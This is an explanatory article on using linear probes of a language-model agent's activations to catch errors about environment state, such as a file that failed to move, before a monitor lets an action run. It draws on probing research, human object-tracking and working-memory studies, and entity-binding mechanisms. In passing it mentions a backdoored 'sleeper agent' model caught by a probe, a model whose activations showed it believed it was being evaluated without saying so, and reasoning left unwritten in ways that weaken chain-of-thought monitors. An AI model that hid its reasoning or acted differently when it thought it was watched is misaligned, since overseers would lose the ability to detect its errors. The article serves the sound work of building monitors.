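# Reading an AI agent's internal world state to catch errors before it acts

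## Agents, environment state and probes

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a program that runs code. At each step the model reads what has happened so far, picks an action and receives the result. Its environment changes as it works, as files move, pages load and commands fail. Some of an agent's mistakes come from poor planning or missing knowledge. Others happen because the agent acts as though a file or setting were in a different state from its actual one.

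Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have methods for estimating which facts a model's internal numbers encode. If those methods could recover the model's version of a fact such as a file's location, a second program, called a monitor, might stop a bad action before it runs. Such monitoring is meant to catch honest errors as much as misconduct. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists mistakes first among the things overseers may need to detect.

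### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the pattern that agents still follow. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation *oₜ* from its environment and chooses an action *aₜ* based on the context, which is the running record of everything so far (*o₁*, *a₁*, …, *oₜ₋₁*, *aₜ₋₁*, *oₜ*). *ReAct* added a second kind of move, the thought, which is free text the model can use to break up a goal, note its progress or pick out what matters in the last result. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it joins the context, where later steps can use it. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal-assistant agent, has the same cycle of thought, action and observation. The action is a tool call, and the tool's return value joins the context before the next thought.

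The agent gets information about its environment only as text, and old text stays in the context alongside new text. A folder listing from step 4 is still there at step 30, even if files have moved since.

*ReAct* (2022) includes an example from a text game set in a house. An agent that acted without writing thoughts failed to register from its context that a sink basin held no pepper shaker, and it kept issuing actions as if the shaker were there.

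### Inside the model

A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("report.csv" might become three or four tokens). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a standard layer has two parts, attention and a small network called an MLP. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP works on each position separately, and often transforms the information there or adds facts that the model learned in training.

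Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The vector at any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier parts of the model have added, as the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. One layer can add information to it that a much later layer uses. "Activations" are all the intermediate numbers that the model computes on a given input, including the residual stream.

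Attention moves information between positions through a weighted lookup. At each position, the model computes a query and compares it with a key at every position it can attend to. It turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, then mixes information from those positions in those proportions. Each layer runs many of these lookups, called heads, in parallel. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process. It generates a command to delete a folder the same way it generates a sentence, one token at a time.

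Once a language model has computed the vectors, or activations, for a stretch of text, later text cannot change them. If the agent wrote "moving the file to the archive" and an error message followed, the activations at the first phrase stay as they were, and the model has to resolve the conflict at later positions. The model's design also reserves no fixed position for information such as a file's location. That information might be stored at the tokens of the file's name, at the error message, at the last position before the next command, or at several of these. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes raw activations as opaque to a human reader, so nobody can find the information just by looking at them.

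### The file that did not move

In an invented example, an agent is tidying some folders. At step 5 it sends a command to move report.csv from a temporary folder to an archive. The move fails and the tool returns an error message, but the agent carries on with other folders. At step 25 it is about to delete the temporary folder, which still contains the only copy of report.csv.

The environment state is the set of facts that hold at a given step. In this example, report.csv is in the temporary folder. The internal world state is whatever the model's activations encode about those facts, right or wrong. By step 25, they may encode that the file is in the archive. The decoded state is the monitor's estimate of the internal world state, usually expressed as probabilities, such as 85% for the archive and 15% for the temporary folder. Any two of these three states can differ.

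The agent could have failed at observing, tracking or choosing. If the tool had returned a blank line instead of the error message, the failure would have been in observing, because nothing in the context would have revealed the failed move. In the original case the message did arrive, so if the activations at step 25 encode the archive, the agent failed to keep track. If they encode the right folder and the agent deletes it anyway, the failure is in choosing. Psychologists study a human counterpart of this tracking, called object files, which are temporary records that hold an object's changing properties together.

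Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, make much the same distinctions and further divide the failures of choice. An agent may have the wrong preferences, or it may have suitable information and preferences that fail to determine what it does. They study this in a small text maze, a 9 × 9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The agent receives the entire grid at every step, so a missing observation can hardly explain a bad move, and the experimenters always know the true state. Few real tasks meet these conditions.

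These failures can lead to the same command, and the transcript is not a reliable way to tell them apart. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 failed question-answering runs by hand. They attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, which is a failure in observing. They classified another 47% as "reasoning error", which includes losing track of a fact, choosing badly despite knowing it, and getting stuck in a loop. Separating these causes would help a monitor respond appropriately.

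In the folder case, if the model's activations encode the file as archived, deleting the temporary folder is consistent with the decoded state. To catch the error, the monitor needs outside evidence, such as the error message from step 5 or a fresh listing of the folder. If the activations encode the file as still in the temporary folder, the decoded state conflicts with the command, and the monitor can flag the command without other evidence. The monitor can also decode the activations incorrectly. If it decodes "archive" when they encode "temporary folder", it reports a confusion the model doesn't have, and the opposite mistake hides a real one.

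When an agent is deleting a single file, a monitor that can list the folder doesn't need to decode the agent's internal state, and listing the folder is the better safeguard. Decoding may be worthwhile when a task involves hundreds of facts, some of which take a lot of time or resources to check, because it might narrow down which ones the agent is wrong about. Whether it does this well enough is an empirical question.

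The last useful time to take a reading is after the model has settled on the command and before the tool runs it. Okcu and colleagues take readings twice in each step, from the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, and from the last three tokens of the reasoning, immediately before the action. In the folder case, a monitor could also take a reading right after the error message. A reading of "temporary folder" at step 5 and "archive" at step 25 would suggest that the model registered the failure and later lost track of it, while "archive" at both steps would suggest that it never registered the failure.

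Today's monitors rely on written reasoning, which is far easier to read than activations. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a UK AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, describes the now common arrangement in which a second language model reviews the agent's actions, its reasoning text or both. It also reports that many of the properties this arrangement depends on are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives evidence that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, auditing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found cases where the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being evaluated, though it never wrote this. Written reasoning can also miss state errors because an agent has little reason to write down where every file is, and wrong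 assumptions often go unwritten.

### What a probe is

The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) distinguishes the original model, which turns an input *x* into internal vectors, from the probe, which maps the vector from one chosen layer to a property *z*. Training the probe does not change the original model.

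To build one for the folder case, a researcher would run the agent through a few thousand tidying tasks in which some moves fail. At the last token before each command, the researcher saves the residual stream from one layer and labels it 1 if the file is still in the temporary folder and 0 if it is not. A linear probe then learns one weight for each number in the vector. It multiplies, adds up, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

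*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the saved vector, *w* the weights, *b* the constant and σ the squeezing function. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to match the predictions to the labels as closely as possible, and the researcher then scores the probe on tasks left out of training. The weights *w* also define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far *h* lies along it. Probes with extra nonlinear layers can detect facts that are encoded in more complex ways, but Barez and colleagues warn that a powerful probe may itself compute the answer from other information.

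The labels in this recipe record the environment state because researchers can look it up, whereas they can't directly observe the agent's internal world state. Researchers hope that the agent tracks the file correctly in most of the training runs, so that the probe learns how the model encodes "still in the temporary folder". The probe's output should then match the model's internal state even when the model is wrong about the file. A probe that instead detects traces of the error message would score well without reading that internal state.

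Accuracy can be misleading when failures are rare. If 95% of moves succeed, a probe that always outputs "moved" is 95% accurate but detects no failures. Many studies therefore report the AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. With 100 saved vectors from failed moves and 100 from successful moves, there are 10,000 pairs, and the AUC is the share in which the failed move scores higher, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not depend on how common failures are, so it is useful for comparing probes, but it does not show where to set the threshold for an alarm.

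Very simple probes can score very high. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The experimenters took pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, averaged the activations on each side, and used the difference between the averages as their direction, without training a probe on the bad behaviour. Scores along that direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that triggered and normal behaviour lay so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them. The location of one file among dozens is unlikely to be as easy to read from an agent's activations.

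### Information present and information used

A good score on new tasks, with suitable controls for what the probe could have learned unaided, shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The information may be what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" from earlier processing, which later layers never use. In an experiment Belinkov describes, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some property, so the property could not help with the task. They found that probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

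To test for use, researchers have to interfere. One method removes the information. Given the probe's direction *w*, they subtract from each vector the part that lies along it,

*h̃* = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

and watch whether the model's behaviour changes. When Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a language model by repeating this kind of step, Belinkov reports, a high probe score did not necessarily go with a large drop in performance. An earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues came out the other way. They used a probe for whether a verb's subject is singular or plural to adjust the activations, and the model got better at test sentences that turn on exactly that. So probes sometimes find what the model uses and sometimes do not, and one has to check case by case. Even the check is lopsided: a large effect from a clean removal is good evidence of use,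 while no effect may only mean that the model keeps a second copy elsewhere.

The other method, activation patching, copies information from one run into another. In the folder case, a researcher would take the part of the vector along the probe's direction from a run in which the move succeeded and use it to replace the same part in the run in which the move failed. If the agent would have retried the move but now deletes the folder, the model was using that part of the vector.

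How much this matters depends on the monitor's purpose. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and triage, where it is enough to know that the information is present, but reject them as proof of what drives a model's behaviour. Suppose the probe at step 25 gives "temporary folder" only because a trace of the error message remains in the residual stream, while the delete command came from another part of the computation that represented the file as being in the archive. The decoded state would still be a good enough reason to hold up the deletion, but it would be wrong as a diagnosis, because it suggests that the agent knew the file was in the temporary folder and issued the command anyway.

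## What psychology knows about keeping track of objects

People also lose track of objects, and psychologists have spent decades measuring when. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls how many objects a person has to follow and how alike they are, and knows the true state of each one. This helps to distinguish errors that can look the same from outside, such as forgetting an object's colour and confusing it with a neighbour's.

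### Object files

The standard account of object files comes from a 1992 paper by Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs. Treisman describes the experiment behind it in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*. Two squares appear on a screen, and a letter flashes in each. The empty squares then move to new positions, a letter appears in one of them, and the person names it as quickly as possible. People answer about 30 milliseconds sooner if the letter first appeared in that same square than if it first appeared in the other. The experimenters kept the time and distance between the two letters the same in both cases, so only the square's continuous movement could link the old letter to the new one.

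They propose that the visual system opens a temporary record for each square. The record stays with the square as it moves and holds whatever the person saw there. Treisman gives the example of a frog that turns into a prince. An onlooker would see one character transformed, because the record continues even though everything in it is new. Similarly, when report.csv is moved, an agent has to treat it as the same file and update its record of which folder the file is in.

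Sasi, Friedman and Lamy, in *The go no-go reviewing paradigm*, report that researchers have had difficulty replicating the 30-millisecond effect, and they offer a more reliable version of the task. The concept of an object file is still in use. Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026), in *Probing the language of perception*, define it as a representation that keeps referring to an object over time while retaining its current and recent features. Because an object file retains recent features as well as current ones, it can still hold an old value after the object has changed.

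### Following identical things

In the letter experiment, people had two squares to follow. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, used more objects and made them all look the same. Seven students watched ten identical white crosses. Between one and five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. The trial ended if the student's eyes moved. At some point a cross briefly turned into a solid square, and the student had to press a key only if that cross was a target. The targets looked like the other crosses by then, so a student could answer correctly only by having followed them from the start.

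The students missed more target flashes and responded more slowly as the number of targets rose, but with five targets they still responded to 85.6% of the flashes. Individual error rates at five targets ranged from 6% to 28%.

Perhaps the students were checking the targets one at a time. A serial method like this keeps a table of the targets' locations. It visits each location in turn, treats the nearest cross as the target, and updates the entry with that cross's position. If the objects move too far between visits, the nearest cross may be the wrong one, and from then on the method tracks the wrong cross with no sign of the error.

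For a second experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm designed displays that would defeat this method. The displays had four targets and four distractors, the objects moved faster, and another object was always close to each target. They simulated the serial method on these displays and predicted that it would be less than 8% accurate even at the fastest speed of attention in the literature, or less than 20% accurate if it also extrapolated each target's motion. Under their most conservative assumptions, it could reach about 40%. Eleven graduate students correctly identified 87% of target flashes.

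Pylyshyn and Storm took this as support for a small set of mental pointers that stick to objects and follow them in parallel. They also noted that a purely parallel process wouldn't explain the decline with more targets unless the pointers share a limited resource, leaving less for each as targets are added.

### A limit near four

The crosses stayed on the screen throughout, but in experiments on working memory the objects usually disappear before the test. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one time. Steven Luck and Edward Vogel found in 1997 that people could retain only about four colours, or four orientations, from a brief display. But people could retain both the colour and the orientation of four objects, and they did just as well when each object had four relevant features, sixteen in total. So the limit seemed to apply to the number of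 objects rather than the number of features.

Drawing on evidence from many tasks, Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, concluded that people can hold about four "chunks" on average, with a range of three to five. He regards the older figure of seven, from George Miller's 1956 review, as a rough estimate of what people can hold with help from other strategies. A chunk is a group of items strongly associated with one another and weakly associated with the other groups in use. For example, the twelve letters "fbicbsibmirs" form four chunks for someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

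Because of chunking, the limit of four appears only when the experimenter stops people from grouping or rehearsing the items, for example by showing too many at once or by making people repeat a word aloud. Cowan also looked for sudden changes in performance. In some tasks, people become markedly slower or less accurate once they have to hold more than four items. Chunking also matters when counting an agent's entities, because forty log files that always move together might amount to a single item.

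### Fixed slots or a shared resource

A limit of about four objects could mean that memory has a few slots, each holding one object or nothing. It could also mean that people divide a limited resource among all the objects, so each additional object makes their memory of the others less precise.

Zhang and Luck (2008), in *Discrete fixed-resolution representations in visual working memory*, found a way to measure the number of memories and their precision separately. Eight people saw three or six coloured squares for a tenth of a second. After a blank interval of 0.9 seconds, a marker showed which square to report, and they clicked on its colour on a wheel. If they remembered the square, their answers should cluster around the right colour. If they did not, their answers should fall anywhere. Zhang and Luck fitted a mixture of the two:

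*p*(error) = *Pₘ* · *φ*(error; SD) + (1 − *Pₘ*) · 1/360

Here *φ* is a bell-shaped curve centred on the right colour, SD is its width, and *Pₘ* is the probability that the square was in memory. The last term represents guesses spread evenly over the 360 degrees of the wheel. *Pₘ* was 0.84 with three squares and 0.41 with six. Multiplying by the number of squares gives about 2.5 remembered squares in both cases. The width hardly changed, at 20.8° and 23.3°. People seemed to remember two or three squares fairly well and to know nothing about the others.

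Zhang and Luck then tested whether people could divide their memory unevenly. They compared a shared resource to a bottle of juice, which someone can pour mostly into one cup while leaving a few drops for the others. Slots are more like juice boxes, which can go to different people but always hold the same amount. In the experiment, a line pointed to one of four squares, and that square was tested on 70% of trials. If memory worked like the bottle, the 22 participants should have kept very imprecise memories of the other three squares. They remembered those squares less often than when lines pointed to all four, but just as precisely when they did. *Visual Working Memory Cannot Trade Quantity for Quality* describes another experiment, which tried to get people to hold every item at low resolution by making them report all of them, but they could not do it.

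In the same year, Paul Bays and Masud Husain argued that every item in a scene gets some of a shared resource, and that attention or a planned eye movement can shift more of it to one item. In the simplest version, the total is fixed, so precision (one divided by the variance of the errors) is proportional to 1/*N* for *N* items. Going from one item to four would double the width of the error curve. *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* reports that this version often fails to match the data. Later models use a power law in which the total can change with the number of items. These models fit very well, though critics complain that they describe the decline in precision without explaining it.

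Resource models must also explain the answers that look like guesses. Precision may vary, leaving some memories so vague that the answers land almost anywhere. *No Evidence for an Item Limit in Change Detection* describes how a model with variable precision and no guessing reproduced the rise in "guesses" that Zhang and Luck had attributed to full slots.

Other results are harder to explain with slots. In the experiments in *Little Support for Discrete Item Limits in Visual Working Memory*, people reported the colours of all the items in a display one after another. An earlier group had found that errors became almost random after the third report. In these experiments, errors still clustered around the right colour at every report and for every number of items, so people knew something about even the last items at least some of the time. *Failure of self-consistency in the discrete resource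 model of visual working memory* used data from eight studies to estimate each person's number of slots in two ways, from the rate of guessing and from the number of items at which precision stops getting worse. The slot model requires the two estimates to agree, but they did not. *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates of Memory* adds that few studies have reproduced the sharp levelling-off at three items that Zhang and Luck reported, although the width does generally stop growing at some number of items.

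Researchers have a similar dispute over whether people track objects with a fixed set of four pointers. George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri reported in 2007 that people could track up to eight slow-moving objects but only one at very high speeds, which a fixed set of four doesn't predict.

Ma, Husain and Bays (2014) review the field in *Changing concepts of working memory* and favour the resource view, which two of them had helped to develop. More recent work emphasises interference between items. *A tutorial for estimating Bayesian hierarchical mixture models for visual working memory* treats Zhang and Luck's formula as a restricted case of an interference model, in which memories of different items compete when a person tries to recall one. Together, these studies make it hard to defend the strict claim that people know nothing about items beyond the third or fourth. A practical limit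 of a few items, under the conditions Cowan set out, still holds whichever view is right.

How people organise the items also matters near that limit. Huang and Doeller (2026), in *Eye movements reflect capacity-dependent organization of working memory*, gave people items with a hidden order that could reduce the load on memory. With three items, the better performers looked at them in that order while learning them. With four, this pattern broke down, and the order appeared mainly in where people looked afterwards, while holding the items in memory.

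### The right property on the wrong object

Zhang and Luck's formula has no place for an accurate report of the wrong square. If someone remembers that a square was green but it was the one next to the marked square, the answer will usually be far from the right colour, and the formula counts it as a guess. Psychologists call this a swap error. A later version of the formula adds a term for it:

*p*(answer) = *p*ₜ · *φ*(target) + *p*ₙ · *φ*(other items) + *p*ᵤ · 1/360

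The three probabilities add up to one, and *p*ₙ is the rate of swaps. *The association between working memory precision and the nonlinear dynamics* applied this formula to data from 33 people who recalled colours from displays of up to six items. As the number of items rose, precision fell and both swaps and guesses became more common, but guesses increased more than swaps.

Treisman had found a similar error in perception. She flashed displays for about a fifth of a second and asked people to report two digits first, then any coloured letters they had seen. On about a third of trials they combined one item's colour with another item's letter, nearly as often as they reported a correct combination. Another experiment showed that people could know a property was present without knowing what it belonged to. They looked for either an orange letter or an H, and when they placed the target more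 than one square from its true position, they still identified it correctly about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the target was a combination, such as a red X or a blue O, and they got the position wrong, they did no better than chance at identifying it.

Treisman saw no sign that people swap features more often between items that look alike. They gave a large triangle the blue from a small outline circle as readily as the blue from another large triangle. Nearness did affect the serial method that Pylyshyn and Storm simulated, but that method was hypothetical, and the students did far better than it would have.

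Swapped locations are worse for a monitor than missing ones because the decoded state would not look uncertain. If an agent represents report.csv as being in budget.csv's folder, a probe may well return that folder with high confidence, and the folder will be a real one from the task.

### The cost of updating

Most of these experiments ask people to remember a fixed set of items, and replacing those items takes further work. Cowan's estimates exclude the N-back task, in which a person compares each new item with the one *n* places earlier, because constantly updating the set may itself use up storage. That could explain why the task is hard even when *n* is three.

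Old values can also interfere. According to Sasi and colleagues, the core claim of object-file theory is that attending to an object automatically retrieves its recent history. This helped in the letter experiment because the old letter was sometimes the right answer. If the letter had changed, people would have retrieved an outdated one.

Psychologists have long argued over whether memories fade with time or are only disrupted by other memories. Cowan calls the question nearly intractable in people, since anything that looks like fading could be interference from earlier or later items. A language model's activations for earlier text, however, do not fade, so an error about an old fact has to come from how the model first processed the fact or from how later positions retrieve and use it.

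### Five predictions for agents

The psychologists who ran these studies made no claims about language models. The predictions below are extrapolations from their results, with the folder-tidying agent as the example.

1. Accuracy falls as the agent tracks more entities. If the agent has *K* slots and guesses correctly with probability *g* when a file isn't in one, its accuracy on *N* files is 1 up to *K*, and after that

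   accuracy = *K*/*N* + (1 − *K*/*N*) · *g*

With four slots and ten equally likely folders, a model would get every file right when tracking up to four, 70% when tracking six and 55% when tracking eight. With a shared resource, its accuracy would decline gradually, without an initial flat stretch and sudden bend. Accuracy that stays level from two files to several hundred would count against the prediction in either form. Since more files usually mean more text, the test has to hold context length constant. It also has to cover one model and one kind of task at a time, because averaging over different values of *K* would smooth out the bend.

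2. Many errors are swaps between similar or adjacent entities. When the agent is wrong about report.csv, it should often name the folder of a file with a similar name or of one mentioned nearby in the context. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other folders, the prediction fails. If swaps are common but just as likely between dissimilar, distant files, only the part about similarity and position fails. Treisman's results make that outcome quite possible.

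3. Replaced values intrude after an update. Suppose a file moves from folder A to B and then to C. The agent's wrong answers should be A or B more often than folders that the file was never in, and the errors should increase with the number of earlier moves. The result to look for on the other side is old locations turning up no more often than folders mentioned equally often and equally recently in connection with other files.

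4. A second tracking task lowers capacity. An agent that also has to follow which software tests are passing should make more mistakes about files. The comparison needs a control in which the agent reads the same text about the tests but has no need to keep track of them. Equal accuracy in both conditions would count against the prediction. Cowan lists a rival view on which different kinds of material have separate limits, and on that view the extra task would do harm only if it also concerned files, or something much like them.

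5. Entities without distinguishing features are lost first. Files called tmp_01, tmp_02 and tmp_03 should cause more errors than an invoice, a photograph and a spreadsheet that go through the same number of moves. Equal error rates would count against this. The human evidence for it is the weakest of the five, since Pylyshyn and Storm's students followed identical crosses rather well. The reason to expect it anyway is that someone who loses a distinctive object can find it again by its appearance, while a lost cross looks like all the others. Caulfield and colleagues are studying whether object files themselves separate the features that pick an object out from those that do not.

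### Looking back

The main reason to doubt that these findings apply to language models is that a model, unlike a person in a memory experiment, can look back at its whole context. Zhang and Luck showed their squares for only a tenth of a second. Cowan excludes experiments in which the display remains visible during recall, because people can then refill their memory as they go. By that rule, asking a model about a file whose location is stated in its context would not measure its memory capacity.

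People also avoid relying on memory when they can look again. *The World as an External Memory* describes an experiment in which people copied a pattern of blocks. They normally looked back at the pattern often. When the experimenters added a delay to each look, people looked less often and relied more on memory, and they took longer even not counting the delays. So the limits that psychologists measure arise partly because their experiments make looking again difficult or impossible.

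This weakens the predictions about capacity the most. If a model can fetch each file's location when needed, there may be no reason for accuracy to fall at four files or even at forty. Attention weight resembles a shared resource because each lookup has a fixed total, but a model can put nearly all of it on a single position and has many lookups to use.

The predictions about swaps and replaced values depend less on whether a model can look back through its context. People copying blocks look back at the blocks and see them as they are now, but a model doing so finds a file's old folder written as plainly as the new one. It still has to pick the right file's entry and the latest version of it. If a later command moved the whole folder, the file's current location may not be written anywhere in the context.

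## How a language model links an entity to its properties

Looking back through the context only helps if the model finds the right entry. Suppose the context puts an apple in box F, a computer in box Q and a document in box X, and ends with the words "Box F contains the". To continue with "apple", the model has to connect box F with the apple rather than the computer. Researchers call this link between an entity and its property a binding. Experimenters assign objects to boxes at random for each test, so the model can't have learned the binding in training and has to work it out from the context.

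*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that most experiments on binding are limited to descriptions like this one, in which nothing moves afterwards.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models pairs of sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model adds the same marker, called a binding identifier, to an entity and its property. "Alice" and "France" get marker 0, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get marker 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's marker.

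In their account, the activations at a country's token are a simple sum:

activations = *f*(country) + *b*(*k*)

Here *f* encodes which country it is and *b*(*k*) is the marker for pair *k*. If this is right, a researcher can swap the markers without changing the countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference *b*(1) − *b*(0) by averaging over many examples, then added it at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand". LLaMA-30b's accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second. A model that had just lost the bindings would have scored about 50%, so this one was matching each person with the other's country. Swapping the markers on the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

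The markers are fairly general. Using markers from a task about coloured shapes, the model answered 71% of questions about three people correctly. It got 88% right with markers from the people task itself, and chance was 33%. But when Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs very similar markers, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart. They also found a question-answering task in which the model did not use binding identifiers.

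*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that the markers mainly encode order. In effect, they label a pair as the first, second or third in the context.

### From the question to the answer

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of the model that use this information. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, they traced how Llama-7B answers the box question with seven boxes and found 72 attention heads in four groups. One group works at the "F" in the description and gathers information about its clause. A second, at the "F" in the question, uses that information to identify the right object's position in the list. A third carries this position to the last token, "the". The fourth uses the position to attend to "apple" and copies that word's content to the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

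Until the final step, the heads mostly pass along a position in the list. The researchers tested this by copying the outputs of the middle groups of heads from a run that asked about the third box into a run that asked about the first box and used different boxes and objects. The model then named the third object in the second run's list. If the heads had been carrying an object's name, the model would have named the object from the run they were copied from.

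The 72 heads were enough to do the task. Llama-7B still got 66% of questions right, the same as the complete model, when the outputs of all other heads were replaced by averages. With random sets of 72 heads, it got almost none right. A version trained further on arithmetic reached 82%, largely with the same heads.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed the process through a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. They describe a mechanism called a lookback, in which the model makes two copies of an identifier. One copy, the address, sits beside a piece of information that may be useful later. The other, the pointer, goes to the token where the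 model needs that information. Attention matches the pointer with the address and fetches whatever is stored there. The model does this twice:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for Carla and the cup hold identifiers that amount to "second character" and "second object".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" holds copies of both identifiers as an address, together with an identifier of its own, "second drink".
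3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their identifiers also reach the last token, as pointers. Attention matches them with the address at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds "second drink" but not the word "coffee". Between layers 52 and 56, another lookback uses "second drink" to fetch the word.

One experiment shows the difference between holding a pointer and an answer. The researchers ran the model on a second story, with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, where the right answer was tea. They then put the vector from that story's last token into the original run. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers the vector contained "first drink", and the first drink in the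 original story was beer.

The model must store addresses in advance because it reads the story before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it labels information that might be useful instead of answering every possible question. They studied only stories where the model answered correctly, so their account describes successful retrieval.

Lookbacks affect where a monitor should read the model's internal state. If an agent handles files in the same way, a probe at the last token before a command might find "third file in the listing" in the middle layers and the folder's name only in the last few layers. A probe trained to detect folder names would miss the earlier stage.

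A file has several properties, such as a folder, an owner and a size. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes models that track these properties with one index for the entity and another for the relation, like the row and column of a table. Changing the activations that encode these indices changed the models' answers systematically.

### When position is not enough

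Position works well as an index when there are only a few entities. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine position with two other ways of retrieving an entity. For example, a model might be given the list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked "What does Tim love?"

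- The positional mechanism looks for the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group containing "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to "tea".

The three mechanisms normally give the same answer. To separate them, the researchers ran the model on a rearranged list, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the vector at the last token into the run on the original list. Ann was in the second group of the rearranged list, so the positional mechanism would give "jam", the second item in the original. The lexical mechanism would give "ale", Ann's item in the original. The reflexive mechanism would give "pie", and if the copied vector had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

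The positional mechanism weakens in the middle of a long list. With 20 groups, it controlled the answer almost alone at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the positional signal spread over several neighbouring groups, while the lexical and reflexive signals still picked out one group each.

The reflexive mechanism compensates for the fact that tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. Recording "tea" at the token "Tim" would help the model answer "Who loves tea?", but it can't do this because "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text. Instead, it stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and retrieves it from there when answering the question.

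The researchers combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

score(*i*) = *w*ₚ · *N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *r*]

*N* is a bell curve centred on the group *p* that the positional mechanism selects, and its width σ changes along the list. Each square bracket equals 1 for the group that the lexical or reflexive mechanism selects and 0 for all others. The weights *w* set the strength of each mechanism. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the output of a small Gemma model. A formula with only a sharp positional signal scored 0.44, which was worse than treating all groups as equally likely (0.50).

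The model can still answer correctly when the positional signal is blurred. These experiments deliberately made the mechanisms disagree, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the others, the model consistently chose the right entity. But when they put up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, the lexical mechanism lost influence, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. A long agent transcript could have the same effect, and probably a worse one, because tool outputs mention many other files and folders, while the filler contained nothing to keep track of.

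### Two entities at one token

The token for one entity can also hold information about another. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience or bravery that the text implied without naming. They saved the residual stream at the end of every sentence and trained a probe to identify the traits of all the characters described up to that point.

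The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. It did much worse on earlier characters, except for the first. The model encoded "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" in almost unrelated directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. Both slots are parts of a single vector, unlike the memory slots in Zhang and Luck's theory.

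The model uses the prior-entity slot only for some purposes. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", Bob's tokens also carry information about Alice. Patching that information changed the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?", and steering it could make the model report that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But when the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, or which character was tall, patching Bob's tokens had almost no effect, while patching Alice's own tokens changed the answer. A probe could detect from Bob's tokens that Alice was tall, but the model did not use this copy of the fact to answer either question.

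A monitor's probe at one file's name might therefore correctly report the folder of the file listed just before it, by reading a copy of that information that the model doesn't use to write the agent's next command.

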